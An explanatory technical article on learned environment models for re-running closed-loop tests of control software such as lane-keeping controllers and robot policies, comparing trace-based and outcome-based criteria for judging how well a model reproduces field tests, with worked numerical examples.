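# Learned Environment Models for Re-running Closed-Loop Tests of Control Software

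## Closed-loop tests and what an environment model replaces

A learned environment model is fitted to recordings of real tests and predicts how a machine's surroundings respond to the software controlling it. Engineers use such models to re-run tests on a computer when the real test needs a road, a laboratory or a patient. The software under test, called the controller, turns sensor readings into actions many times a second, such as steering a car, moving a robot arm or dosing insulin. Engineers can't write down all the test inputs in advance, as they could for a sorting routine, because each action changes what the sensors register next. A test that keeps this loop of action and response intact is a closed-loop test, and a closed-loop test in the real environment is a field test.

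In *Environment Imitation*, Shin, Shin and Bae (2022) use a lane-keeping controller to explain the arrangement. At each time step t, the controller reads d_t, the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane, and sets a steering angle a_t. Everything between that command and the next distance reading belongs to the environment, including the motor that turns the wheels, the grip of the tyres, the road surface and the sensor. Most of the vehicle therefore counts as part of the environment, because only the control software is under test. The test log is the sequence of pairs (d_0, a_0), (d_1, a_1) and so on to the end of the test.

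The engineer uses the log to compute whether the controller did its job. Shin, Shin and Bae (2024), in *Virtual Environment Model Generation for CPS Goal Verification using Imitation Learning*, measure the largest distance from the lane centre during the test and require it to stay below a limit, which an industrial standard such as ISO 11270 can supply. Their 2022 paper adds up the distances over the whole test. A vehicle that swerves widely once but otherwise keeps to the lane centre may pass on the sum and fail on the maximum.

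### The loop in two lines

Write s_t for whatever the controller senses at step t (here simply d_t). The closed loop is then

a_t = π(s_t)

s_(t+1) = δ(s_t, a_t)

where π is the controller and δ the environment. Starting from s_0, the first line gives a_0, the second gives s_1, the first gives a_1, and so on. The two functions have a very different standing. Shin (2023), in *Data-Driven Environment Model Generation Using Imitation Learning*, points out that π is an engineered artifact, whereas δ is only a name for an unknown process that the controller observes through its sensors. The engineer has the source code of π. Of δ the engineer has logs.

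An environment model is a function, δ_m, fitted to those logs so that it returns a plausible next reading for a given reading and action. Many robotics papers call it a world model. In a simulated run, δ_m replaces δ in the second line. The first line stays the same, so the real controller code still runs as π, but δ_m computes the distance it receives. A bug in the code can therefore show up in the simulated run, as it could on the road.

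The notation needs two refinements. A single distance reading is rarely enough to predict the next one, since two vehicles can both be 10 cm from the centre while one is heading towards the kerb and the other back towards the middle. Shin and colleagues therefore give the model the last several pairs of readings and actions, from which it can infer the direction of travel. The real environment also does not respond identically each time, so δ is better treated as a probability distribution over next readings. A model that returns only the average response will miss the occasional bad run, which may be what the test is meant to find.

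### Why playing back a log cannot test a changed controller

Engineers can feed the sensor readings in a log directly to a new version of the controller, without a model, to see how it responds to those readings.

In a simple invented example, a small test vehicle drives in a lane that extends 50 cm to either side of the centre. Its distance from the centre, d, and its steering angle, a, are positive to the right. Each degree of steering moves the vehicle 4 cm sideways by the next step, so δ(d, a) = d + 4a. The old version of the software steers back by an eighth of a degree for every centimetre of error. An engineer finds it sluggish and writes a new version that steers five times as hard. The log comes from a run of the old version in which the vehicle started 16 cm right of centre.

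| Step | Distance in the log (cm) | Steering in the log (°) | New version's steering on playback (°) | New version's distance in a closed loop (cm) | New version's steering in a closed loop (°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | −2 | −10 | 16 | −10 |
| 1 | 8 | −1 | −5 | −24 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 36 | −22.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −54 | 33.75 |

At step 0 playback is accurate, because the vehicle is at 16 cm and the new version would steer 10° to the left. At step 1 the log supplies a reading of 8 cm to the right, which resulted from the old version's 2° of steering. After 10° of steering, the vehicle would instead be 24 cm to the left of centre and the new version would have to steer right, but on playback it receives the old reading and steers left. From this step on, every recorded reading results from actions that the new version did not take. The playback column shows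 steering commands that die away, while in the closed loop the vehicle swings wider and wider and is out of its lane by step 3.

Playback can also make a sound controller fail a test. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) describes a self-driving car whose new software drives more slowly than the software in the log. The recorded car behind does not brake, because its driver had no reason to when the log was made, so the replay registers a rear-end collision that a real driver would have avoided.

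In the driving literature, the two procedures are called open-loop and closed-loop testing, and companies use both. According to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022), Waymo runs new software releases on its stored logs both ways. An open-loop run presents the software with a single moment from the log and checks its reaction. A closed-loop run starts at a moment in the log and continues with simulated data.

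Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree for three neural networks that steer a car from camera images. They generated 90 driving scenarios. In the open-loop test, each network received a fixed sequence of images and passed if its steering was off by less than 2.5° on average. In the closed-loop test, the network steered a car in a physics simulator and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The verdicts differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of these 152 disagreements, the network passed on fixed images but failed when its steering affected the images it received next. (In the two exceptions, the road was too short for the drift to grow.) In one scenario, the network's steering error was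 below 1° on every image, yet the car still ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre. The percentages depend on the two pass thresholds, and the closed-loop test was itself a simulation. It is harder to attribute the one-sided pattern of disagreement to these choices, and the table above would lead one to expect that pattern. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, under which the open-loop test could replace the closed-loop test, but no rule they found predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

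Better scoring makes open-loop results somewhat more predictive of closed-loop performance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores of driving systems on recorded data with their scores in the CARLA driving simulator. Across seven systems, the distance between planned and recorded path had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance. An open-loop score that penalises collisions and leaving the road, and rewards progress, did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It still put some of them in the wrong order. One very cautious system came third on recorded data but fifth in the simulator, which penalises slow driving. With only eight systems, the correlation is a rough figure, and it concerns the ranking of whole systems. An engineer still needs a closed-loop test to find out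 whether changing one parameter makes a vehicle oscillate.

Playback remains the right tool for any part of the software whose output does not affect its later input during the test. *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation* (2023) recommends plain log replay, level 0 on its scale of driving simulations, for developing perception and prediction algorithms. For example, what the car does next does not affect whether a detector finds the lane marking in a recorded image.

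### Simulators, surrogates and predictors

Three other tools look much like an environment model, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The tool most similar to a learned environment model is a physics simulator that engineers build by hand, with packages such as Webots or Gazebo. It takes the same place in the loop as δ_m and runs the same controller code. Someone has to enter the size of the wheels, the distance between the axles, the friction and the shape of the road. Shin and colleagues argue that software engineers without training in physics find it hard to get these right enough for simulated results to match field results. However, a hand-built simulator uses physical laws that hold outside the conditions of any particular test, while a fitted model has only the regularities in its logs. Shin and colleagues see the main advantage of fitting in domains that have no good simulator,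 and they do not claim that a fitted model should replace one where it exists. Field tests are still necessary after the software passes in a hand-built simulator, because some gap to the real world always remains, and the logs from those tests provide the data an environment model needs.

A second tool is the fast approximation of a slow simulator. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) describes one such tool, ARIsTEO. Its industrial case is a satellite simulation that takes about 84 minutes to compute each simulated day, far too long for a search through thousands of test inputs. ARIsTEO runs the slow model once, fits a fast surrogate to its inputs and outputs, and searches the surrogate for an input that violates a requirement, such as keeping the satellite's orientation within 2 degrees of its target. It then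 tries that input on the slow model. If the slow model also violates the requirement, the search ends; otherwise, ARIsTEO adds the new run to the training data and repeats the cycle. The fitting techniques overlap with those for environment models, but the surrogate has the same inputs and outputs as the entire model under test. Any control logic inside that model becomes part of the approximation, so there is no separate π to replace with a newer version. ARIsTEO also differs in that it confirms violations on the slow simulator, so any errors in how the simulator models the satellite carry over to its results.

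A pass/fail predictor replaces the whole closed loop, including the controller. It takes a description of a test, such as the road's curvature, the speed and the steering gain, and outputs a verdict or a probability of failure. It can help engineers decide which tests to run first, but it runs no controller code and produces no simulated drive to inspect afterwards. If an engineer changes something the description leaves out, such as how the code filters sensor readings, the predictor returns the same verdict for both versions. Some models combine failure prediction with simulation. The world model in *DreamTest* (2026), for example, generates whole episodes but also models the trained agent's actions and predicts failure.

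The name "world model" also causes confusion about what the model is for. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, developers use learned models of the environment to train a controller. Shin and colleagues note that such a model may be inaccurate as long as it helps the controller learn. A model used for testing needs to be accurate, because someone uses its output to decide whether the controller is good enough.

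### Why field tests need repeating, and what a model could save

An engineer can learn little from one field test of a lane-keeping controller, because the next test will come out differently. For his thesis, Shin built a small Lego vehicle with one controller for keeping to the lane and another for keeping its distance from a vehicle ahead. He tried five settings of each controller and five speeds of the leading vehicle, and ran each of the 125 combinations 50 times on a 3 m track. This produced 6,250 logs from about 100 hours of driving. Runs with identical settings still gave different results, which Shin attributes to causes such as sensor noise, the vehicle's starting direction and the battery's charge. Uneven friction between tyres and ground adds to the variation. The amount of scatter also depended on the settings, so an engineer cannot measure it once and assume it for every later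 version.

Even 50 runs give only a rough estimate of a controller's pass rate. If the true pass rate is 90%, the rate observed in n independent tests has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). For 50 tests that is about 4 percentage points, too large to tell a version that passes 90% of the time from one that passes 94%. Halving the error takes 200 tests per version. Running that many with a Lego car takes an afternoon or two, but it would take longer with a full-sized vehicle on a closed road, and some tests are dangerous.

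With an environment model, the engineer would run a few field tests, fit the model to the logs from those tests, and run the repeat tests on a computer. The ENVI method of Shin and colleagues works this way. Engineers would save more time if they could reuse a model fitted to earlier software versions to test a new version that has never been in the field. Shin's 125 combinations contain 25 distinct controller settings. If logs from a handful of these settings were enough to fit a model that was accurate for all 25, most of the hundred hours would be unnecessary.

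But repeating runs in a model reduces only sampling error. In the example, ten thousand simulated runs bring the standard error down to 0.3 percentage points, but only as an estimate of the pass rate in the model. If the model's tyres grip better than the real ones, the estimate will converge on the wrong pass rate.

The model's usefulness depends on whether testing a given controller π against δ_m gives nearly the same result as testing it against δ, and on which controller versions this holds for. Shin's formulation of the problem covers both. The goal is a model whose results match field results across all the versions of interest, while field-testing as few of those versions as possible. These two aims conflict, as the lane example shows. To re-run the new version, a model must predict what happens when a vehicle 16 cm off centre steers by 10°, but the old version's log contains no steering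 angle larger than 2°.

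## Comparing a simulated run with a recorded run

Before using a model to test a new controller version, an engineer can check the model on the version that produced the logs. The engineer keeps a few logs out of the fitting, starts the model from the opening readings of one of them, runs the same controller against the model, and compares the result with the recording. The recorded readings are denoted s_0, s_1, …, s_T and the simulated ones ŝ_0, ŝ_1, …, ŝ_T. A trace criterion measures how closely the simulated readings follow the recorded ones. Criteria differ mostly in how they treat timing, and two sensible criteria can rank the same two models differently.

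### One-step error

The cheapest check needs no simulated run at all. The engineer gives the model a recorded reading and action, compares its prediction with the next recorded reading, and averages the differences over the log:

one-step error = (1/T) Σ |δ_m(s_t, a_t) − s_(t+1)|, summed over t = 0, …, T−1

Shin and colleagues call this the 1-tick loss and say it assumes that the whole run will be realistic if each step is. But the model receives recorded readings throughout, never its own predictions, so the check misses any error that accumulates.

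The small test vehicle's old controller halves the distance from the lane centre at every step. If one model predicts each reading 1 cm too far to the right, and another is wrong by 1 cm alternately to the right and to the left, both have a one-step error of 1 cm. In a simulated run, the constant bias builds up until the controller's corrections balance it, at 2 cm from the true path. The alternating errors partly cancel and leave the vehicle about 0.7 cm off. With a less stable controller, the gap could be much larger.

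When sampling is fast, even a poor model can have a small one-step error. Shin and colleagues' Lego vehicle acts 20 times a second. If it drifts sideways at 20 cm per second, it moves 1 cm between readings, so a model that repeats the latest reading is off by at most 1 cm. In a simulated run with that model, the vehicle would stay where it started, however hard the controller steered.

### Euclidean distance and dynamic time warping

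To catch accumulated error, the engineer has to let the model run on its own predictions and compare whole runs. The Euclidean distance does this step by step:

D = √( Σ (s_t − ŝ_t)² )

A step-by-step comparison assumes that two runs with the same start should match at every step, and it makes no allowance for timing. For example, a vehicle in the recording deviates from its path once, at step 2. Model A reproduces the deviation at step 3, and model B doesn't reproduce it at all. If the runs otherwise match the recording, the comparison counts two errors for model A, at steps 2 and 3, but only one for model B, at step 2, even though model B missed the deviation entirely.

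| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Euclidean distance | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Model A misses the deviation at step 2 and has an extra one at step 3, so its Euclidean distance from the recorded run is √(1² + 1²) = √2. Model B never deviates, so it is wrong only at step 2 and its distance is 1. The distance is therefore smaller for the model in which nothing ever goes wrong, which is a poor choice for a tester.

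Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows one run to stretch or compress locally to fit the other. It pairs the readings of the two runs in order, from first to last. Every reading belongs to at least one pair and may belong to several. The DTW distance is the smallest total difference that any such pairing can achieve, and a computer finds it by filling in a table:

D(i, j) = |s_i − ŝ_j| + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

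The entry D(0, 0) is |s_0 − ŝ_0|, and the last entry, D(T, T), is the distance. For model A, the best pairing matches the recording's second zero with two of A's zeros, the recorded 1 with A's 1, and the last two recorded zeros with A's final zero. The two values in every pair are equal, so the distance is 0. For model B, the recorded 1 can only pair with a zero, which adds 1 to the distance.

Shin and colleagues include DTW because they consider it almost impossible for a simulation of many steps to match a field test exactly, but a model can at least reproduce the pattern. In their experiments, the choice between these three criteria had little effect on the results. DTW is reliable if the test concerns only the largest deviation, because it matches each reading in one run to a reading in the other that differs by no more than the DTW distance. The largest deviations in the two runs therefore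 can't differ by more than that distance.

DTW is much less reliable for anything that depends on time. The run 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 also has a DTW distance of 0 from the recording, although the vehicle spends three steps off its path instead of one. The sum of the deviations, which a requirement might limit, is 1 for the recording and 3 for this run.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) can miss a delay that causes a controller to fail. Suppose a car has to stop for an obstacle 30 m ahead, and its real brakes respond two seconds later than the model's. The speeds, sampled once per second, are 10, 10, 10, 10, 5 and 0 m/s in the recorded run and 10, 10, 5, 0, 0 and 0 m/s in the simulated run. DTW pairs equal speeds with each other, so the distance between the runs is 0. If the car holds each speed for one second, it needs 25 m to stop in the model and 45 m on the road. The controller meets a four-second stopping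 deadline in the simulated run but hits the obstacle in the field.

### Conformance: limits on deviation and delay

Researchers in formal verification, who try to prove that a system meets its requirements, have a similar problem when they compare a design model with the finished product. They call sufficient agreement between the two "conformance", and they define it with limits on both delay and deviation.

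Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, define two runs as (τ, ε)-close if every reading in either run has a counterpart in the other that is less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value. (For machines that switch between modes, the counterpart must also come after the same number of switches.) They want slack in both directions because clocks drift, cheap components respond late and computations round differently. For a given τ, the engineer can compute how much slack in value two runs need:

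ε(τ) = max over i of [ min over k with |t_i − t_k| < τ of |s_i − ŝ_k| ]

The engineer repeats the calculation with the runs exchanged and takes the larger result. In the five-step example, the result is 1 for both models when τ is half a step. When τ is one and a half steps, the result is 0 for model A and still 1 for model B, which shows that A has a timing fault and B is missing an event. In the braking example, the late braking produces a speed difference of 5 m/s when τ is 1.5 seconds, and this difference disappears only when τ exceeds two seconds.

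Within the time window, however, (τ, ε)-closeness ignores the order of events. A vehicle that swerves right and then left (0, 1, −1, 0) matches one that swerves left and then right (0, −1, 1, 0) as soon as τ exceeds one step. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, avoid this by stretching and compressing the timeline without ever reversing it. Their retiming r is a continuous, strictly increasing function that maps each moment of one run to a moment of the other. The Skorokhod distance is the smallest value, over all retimings, of

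max( largest |r(t) − t| , largest |s(r(t)) − ŝ(t)| )

Like DTW, this measure keeps events in order, but it also counts the largest time shift against the model. Using it requires choosing how many seconds of delay are as bad as one unit of deviation. In the five-step example, if one step counts as much as one unit and straight lines join the readings, the distance is 0.5 for model A and 1 for model B. Model A's distance is 0.5 rather than 1 because the best retiming shifts its deviation by half a step, leaving a difference of half a unit in value.

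Deshmukh and colleagues set these weights from engineering tolerances. In one case they compared an ideal aircraft pitch controller with digital versions that read their sensors at fixed intervals. They could tolerate 0.5 seconds of extra settling time or an error of 0.08 radians in the pitch angle, so they set the weights to make each of these equal to a distance of 1. The largest distance they found was 0.012 for the version that read its sensors every 0.01 seconds, 0.39 for the one at 0.3 seconds and 1.51 for the one at 0.5 seconds, so only the slowest version exceeded the tolerance.

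Finding these distances meant searching for the input on which the two systems differ most, which took around a hundred simulations for each version. An engineer with a fitted environment model can't search this way, because every comparison requires a field test. The engineer has only the distances from logged tests, and the largest distance may occur on an input that those tests didn't cover.

### How far apart two field tests are

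Repeated field tests of the same controller give different results, so a model that perfectly reproduced one of Shin's 50 Lego runs at a given setting would not have matched the other 49.

*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) proves that two systems with identical random behaviour can produce runs that are far apart. In its example, a reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width a, so two independent readings lie within ε of each other with probability 2ε/a − (ε/a)². If a vehicle's final position varies evenly over 10 cm, two field tests will end within 1 cm of each other only 19% of the time, and so will a field test and a run simulated by a perfect model.

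An imperfect model can have a smaller average distance from the recordings than a perfect one, so selecting models by distance alone can favor the wrong model. Suppose the deviation in the five-step example is equally likely to occur at step 1, 2 or 3. A model that always returns the average run (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 0.82 from every recording. A new field test has a distance of 0 if the deviation falls on the same step and 1.41 if it doesn't, or 0.94 on average. The model is therefore closer to the recordings than a new field test is on average, even though its largest deviation is a third of the true one.

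Repeated field tests differ from each other, so the spread between them is a better baseline than zero for judging how far a simulated run is from a recorded one. The engineer repeats a field test several times from the same starting conditions, then computes the distance between every two recordings and between each simulated run and each recording. If the simulated runs are typically further from the recordings than the recordings are from each other, the model adds error. If they are closer, the model may be averaging the possible outcomes. The engineer can check this by comparing simulated runs with each other, because an averaging model produces the same run every time and these distances are all 0. For a perfect model, all three sets of distances have the same distribution.

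The yardstick is uncertain when there are few tests. Five field tests give ten pairs, but the ten distances are not independent because each test appears in four pairs. Qin and colleagues describe a way to compute a bound from independent pairs. If k distances are sorted in increasing order, the next distance will be no greater than the one in position (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, with probability at least 1 − α. A 95% bound needs at least 19 independent pairs, because with fewer the position exceeds k. An engineer would therefore need 38 field tests to compute this bound from field tests alone, far more than the handful that a fitted model is supposed to require.

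### When a small distance implies the same verdict

The argument for trace criteria is that two runs which stay close together must pass or fail together. We can make this precise by expressing the requirement as a margin C. For a lane that extends 50 cm to either side of its centre, C is 50 cm minus the vehicle's largest distance from the centre, and the vehicle passes if C is positive. If two runs differ by at most ε at every step, their largest distances from the centre also differ by at most ε, and so do their margins. So if the simulated run passes with a margin above ε, the real run must pass too.

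Qin and colleagues extend this to other requirements and to random behaviour. They need the margin to change only a little when the run changes a little:

|C(s) − C(ŝ)| ≤ H · d(s, ŝ)^γ

Here d is the trace distance, and H and γ are positive constants, both equal to 1 in the lane example. Suppose simulated runs have a margin of at least c with probability 1 − β, and the distance d between a simulated run and a real run is at most ε with probability 1 − α. Then real runs have a margin of at least c − Hε^γ with probability at least 1 − α − β. For example, if 95% of simulated runs stay at least 10 cm inside the lane limit, and 95% of pairs of simulated and real runs differ by at most 6 cm, then at least 90% of real runs stay at least 4 cm inside the limit.

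This guarantee requires a large ε when the environment is noisy. In the example where the final position varies over 10 cm, even a perfect model needs an ε of 7.8 cm to cover 95% of pairs, and all 7.8 cm must be subtracted from the margin. Rare failures are even harder to cover, because a claim about one run in a thousand requires α to be below 0.001, which takes about a thousand pairs of runs.

If the trace distance limits delay, a deadline met in one run also holds in the other, with some loosening. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if one run meets a requirement and the Skorokhod distance to another run is below D, the other run meets a relaxed version of the requirement. Limits on values loosen according to D, and a time window from a to b becomes a window from a − 2D to b + 2D. The factor is 2 because both ends of an interval can move. If the controller brakes within 1 second of detecting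 an obstacle in the simulated run, and time shifts stay below 0.1 seconds, it brakes within 1.2 seconds in the real run. Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos (2014), in *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework*, derive similar rules for automatically rewriting timed requirements.

For some requirements the argument gives only a weak guarantee or none at all. A vehicle that drives 1 mm to the right of the centre line never crosses it, while one that wobbles 1 mm to either side crosses it at every step, so no trace distance above zero guarantees the same number of crossings. The guarantee is nearly as weak for passenger comfort, which Shin and colleagues measure by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If an engineer computes jerk from positions recorded 20 times a second, a 1 mm error that alternates in sign changes the result by 64 m/s³, more than an emergency stop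 produces when the brakes take a fifth of a second to reach full force. The constant H is 64,000 here, so the positions in two runs would have to agree to within about a sixtieth of a millimetre to guarantee that the jerk differs by no more than 1 m/s³.

The argument also works in only one direction, since runs that are far apart may still deserve the same verdict. *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) compares a system whose output swings between −0.5 and 0.5 with a model whose output stays constant at some value between −1 and 1. The two have no run in common. But at every moment, the states the system can reach lie inside the set the model can reach, so if no run of the model enters an unsafe region, no run of the system does either. Roehm and colleagues call this containment reachset conformance. Only the avoidance of unsafe states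 carries over from the model to the system, so the model could not be used to show, for instance, that the system's output keeps returning to zero.

Engineers can also produce this kind of conformance by adding uncertainty to a model until its reachable set contains every measurement, as the software in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (2023) does. With enough uncertainty, though, the reachable set will contain any measurement, and it will also include unsafe states that the real machine would never reach.

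An engineer who cares only about verdicts could skip the traces and compare how often each requirement holds. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2020) does this for a lane-keeping controller's settling time, requiring the probability of settling by any given moment to be nearly the same in both systems. Abbas and colleagues object to relying on requirements alone, because much of what engineers expect from a machine never appears in its specification. Deshmukh and colleagues found an example in two models of an engine's fuel control. According to earlier work, both models met the written requirements on overshoot and settling time, but a search found an input for which the two models produced very different outputs.

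## Comparing test results: pass rates, distributions and rankings

An engineer who uses an outcome criterion compares test results rather than traces. For example, they might compare the share of tests that a controller passes in the model with the share it passes in the field. The right criterion depends on whether the engineer wants to estimate how often a controller passes, rank several versions, or decide whether a version is good enough to release. A model can work well for one of these purposes and fail at another.

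Suppose four versions of a controller have the following pass rates, and a company releases any version that passes at least 75% of its tests.

| Version | Field pass rate | Simulated pass rate | Field verdict | Simulated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | fail | fail |
| B | 60% | 80% | fail | pass |
| C | 70% | 90% | fail | pass |
| D | 80% | 100% | pass | pass |

The model ranks the four versions correctly, and the correlation between the two columns of rates is exactly 1, so an engineer can rely on it to choose which version to develop further. But it overestimates every pass rate by 20 points, so the company would release versions B and C, which should fail. Raising the threshold for simulated pass rates to 95% would correct all four verdicts, but the engineer can only learn the size of the offset from field tests, and a fifth version may have a different offset.

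### Gaps in a pass rate or a measured quantity

Let R_i be the field pass rate of version i, S_i its simulated pass rate and N the number of versions. The simplest criteria average the gap between the two:

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |S_i − R_i|

mean bias error = (1/N) Σ (S_i − R_i)

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests the control software of surgical robots in a learned model, reports the mean bias error alongside two measures of ranking. A positive bias means that the model overestimates pass rates on average. A poor model can still have zero bias, because errors of +20 and −20 points on two versions of the software cancel out, so the absolute error is needed too.

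Even a known bias may not apply to every controller. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a straight line fitted to the results of earlier robot models puts the success rate in the model at 0.919 times the true rate plus 8.7 points, where the true rate comes from a physics simulator. By this fit, a policy with a true success rate of 90% would score about 91%, and one with a true rate of 10% would score about 18%. The models overestimated success because they tended to show a completed task after a failed grasp. An engineer who measured the bias on good controllers would underestimate it for bad ones.

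The same formulas work for a measured quantity, such as the largest distance from the lane centre. To combine several quantities with different units, Shin and colleagues rescaled each of them in their 2022 paper. They computed eight measures of driving quality, including how often the Lego vehicle overshot the lane centre, by how much and for how long, and divided each by its possible range so that it lay between 0 and 1. Their accuracy score is one minus the average gap:

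accuracy = 1 − (1/8) Σ |ψ_field − ψ_model|

where ψ is the rescaled value of one measure and the sum runs over all eight. One large error can disappear in this average. A model that gets seven measures exactly right and misses the size of the overshoots by 30% of the possible range still scores 96%.

### What a score means without a baseline

A high score on such a scale may come from the scale itself. Shin and colleagues also scored a random environment, which changed the sensor reading at random regardless of the controller's actions. It was useless for testing software, yet its accuracy was 82.47%. They attribute this to the eight measures and how these were rescaled. For example, if a vehicle could overshoot up to 12 times in a test, but overshoots twice in the field and four times in the random environment, the gap is 2/12. The random environment therefore scores 83% on that measure,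 even though it doubles the number of overshoots.

The useful part of the scale therefore starts at about 82%. An engineer can rescale the score so that the random environment gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1:

skill = (accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

All of Shin and colleagues' fitted models exceeded 96% accuracy in this test. An accuracy of 96% corresponds to a skill of about 0.77, which is still good because the model's error is less than a quarter of the random environment's. The baseline also depends on the controller. The random environment scored only about 70% for another setting that steered more gently, so the same accuracy for two controller versions can mean different skill.

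A random environment is an easy baseline to beat. An engineer with results from earlier versions could instead guess that a new version will do about as well. For the four versions in the table, guessing 65% each time gives a mean absolute error of 10 points, half that of the model with the perfect correlation, but it can't rank the versions. Verdicts need a baseline too. If nine out of ten versions pass in the field, a model that passes every version matches the field verdict 90% of the time but never catches a bad one. It helps to count wrongly passed and wrongly failed versions separately, since releasing a faulty controller is usually worse than running an extra field test.

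### Distributions of results

Two sets of tests can have the same average but warrant different conclusions. If a vehicle's largest distance from the lane centre is 10, 10, 10 and 70 cm in four field tests and 25 cm in every simulated run, both averages are 25 cm. If the lane extends 50 cm to either side of its centre, the vehicle leaves it only in the fourth field test.

For their 2024 paper, Shin and colleagues compared whole distributions. They measured passenger comfort and safety in every test and recorded how the two varied together. Their "imitation score" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulated results and the field results:

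D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P(x) is the share of simulated runs with result x, Q(x) is the share of field tests with that result, and the sum is over all results (for continuous quantities it becomes an integral). The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

The formula weights each result by its share of the simulated runs, so a model that leaves out a rare failure is penalised only slightly. Suppose a controller fails 1% of its field tests. A model in which it never fails scores ln(1/0.99), or about 0.010. A model in which it fails 3% of the time scores 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99) + 0.03 ln(0.03/0.01), or about 0.013. Lower is better, so the model that never produces the failure ranks above the one that produces it too often.

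Results that occur only in the model have the opposite effect. Q(x) is 0 for such a result, so the score is infinite, even if the result is plausible and merely absent from a small set of field tests. Shin and colleagues compared the model with ten field logs at a time, which give a rough picture of how two quantities vary together. Anyone computing the score has to smooth the field data, and how they smooth it affects the score.

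Shin and colleagues warn that the score's absolute value has no direct interpretation and that nobody should set an acceptance threshold on it. They use the score to compare models, and they report the average errors in comfort and safety separately. Those errors are more useful to an engineer with a safety limit in centimetres.

### Rankings

Researchers who compare robot policies often report a correlation across policies. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, take the correlation between simulated and real success rates as their central measure of a model. The usual choice is the Pearson correlation,

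r = Σ (R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √( Σ (R_i − R̄)² · Σ (S_i − S̄)² )

where R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all versions. It equals 1 if the points (R_i, S_i) lie on any rising straight line, which is why a constant offset of 20 points has no effect on it. The Spearman correlation ρ applies the same formula to the ranks of the versions instead of their rates, so it equals 1 whenever the order is right, whether or not the points lie on a line.

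*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes weaknesses in both the Pearson and Spearman correlations. The Pearson correlation is lower for a model that ranks every policy correctly if its results don't have a linear relationship with the field results. It also depends on how different the policies are, and if they all perform about equally well, small random differences in the field results can change it drastically. The Spearman correlation doesn't reflect the size of the performance gap between wrongly ordered policies, so swapping two nearly equal policies can lower it as much as swapping a good one with a bad one.

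Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the model orders versions i and j differently from the field tests, the violation V(i, j) is the difference between their field pass rates, |R_i − R_j|. Otherwise it is 0. The MMRV takes the worst violation for each version and averages these:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j V(i, j)

Suppose four versions have field pass rates of 40, 70, 72 and 80%. One model swaps the two middle versions in its ranking, and another swaps the two weakest. The Spearman correlation is 0.8 in both cases, but the MMRV is 1 point for the first model and 15 points for the second, which ranks the 40% version above the 70% one.

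The size of an MMRV is hard to judge without knowing the versions' field pass rates. If these are 50, 60, 70 and 80%, a model that reverses the order completely has an MMRV of 25 points. A model that passes every version every time has an MMRV of 15 points, because the formula counts a tie as a violation for the weaker version. If all field pass rates lie within 2 points of each other, the MMRV cannot exceed 2 points. An MMRV of 0 only means that the order is right. The model in the first table has an MMRV of 0, but so would a model that ranked the four versions correctly with pass rates all between 98% and 99%.

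Even a model with a high correlation may not rank the best version first. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared models on eight robot policies, using a physics simulator in place of the real robot. One model had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The three best policies succeeded in 79, 82 and 85% of trials, but the model estimated 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7%. Based on these estimates, the best policy ranked below the other two, and all three would have failed a 75% threshold.

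The correlation can also be high for one test result and near zero for another. *MANIGUARD* (2026) ran three policies in matching scenes on a robot arm and in a hand-built simulator, giving twelve pairs of results. The correlation was 0.91 for completing the task but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. Unsafe behaviour, such as knocking over an object while opening a drawer, occurred in both, but its rate in the simulator did not predict its rate on the robot. A developer who validated this simulator only on task success would not have learned that its violation rates were uninformative.

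A model that is wrong about every version can still rank them correctly if it makes similar errors on all of them. For two versions i and j,

(R_i − R_j) − (S_i − S_j) = (R_i − S_i) − (R_j − S_j)

so the error in the difference between them is the difference between their errors, and any shared error cancels. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, derive a version of this identity for learned models and tested it with 45 policies for a simulated two-legged walker. True scores ranged from 24 to 171, but the model's estimates only from 25 to about 137. It nevertheless put roughly nine out of ten pairs of policies in the right order.

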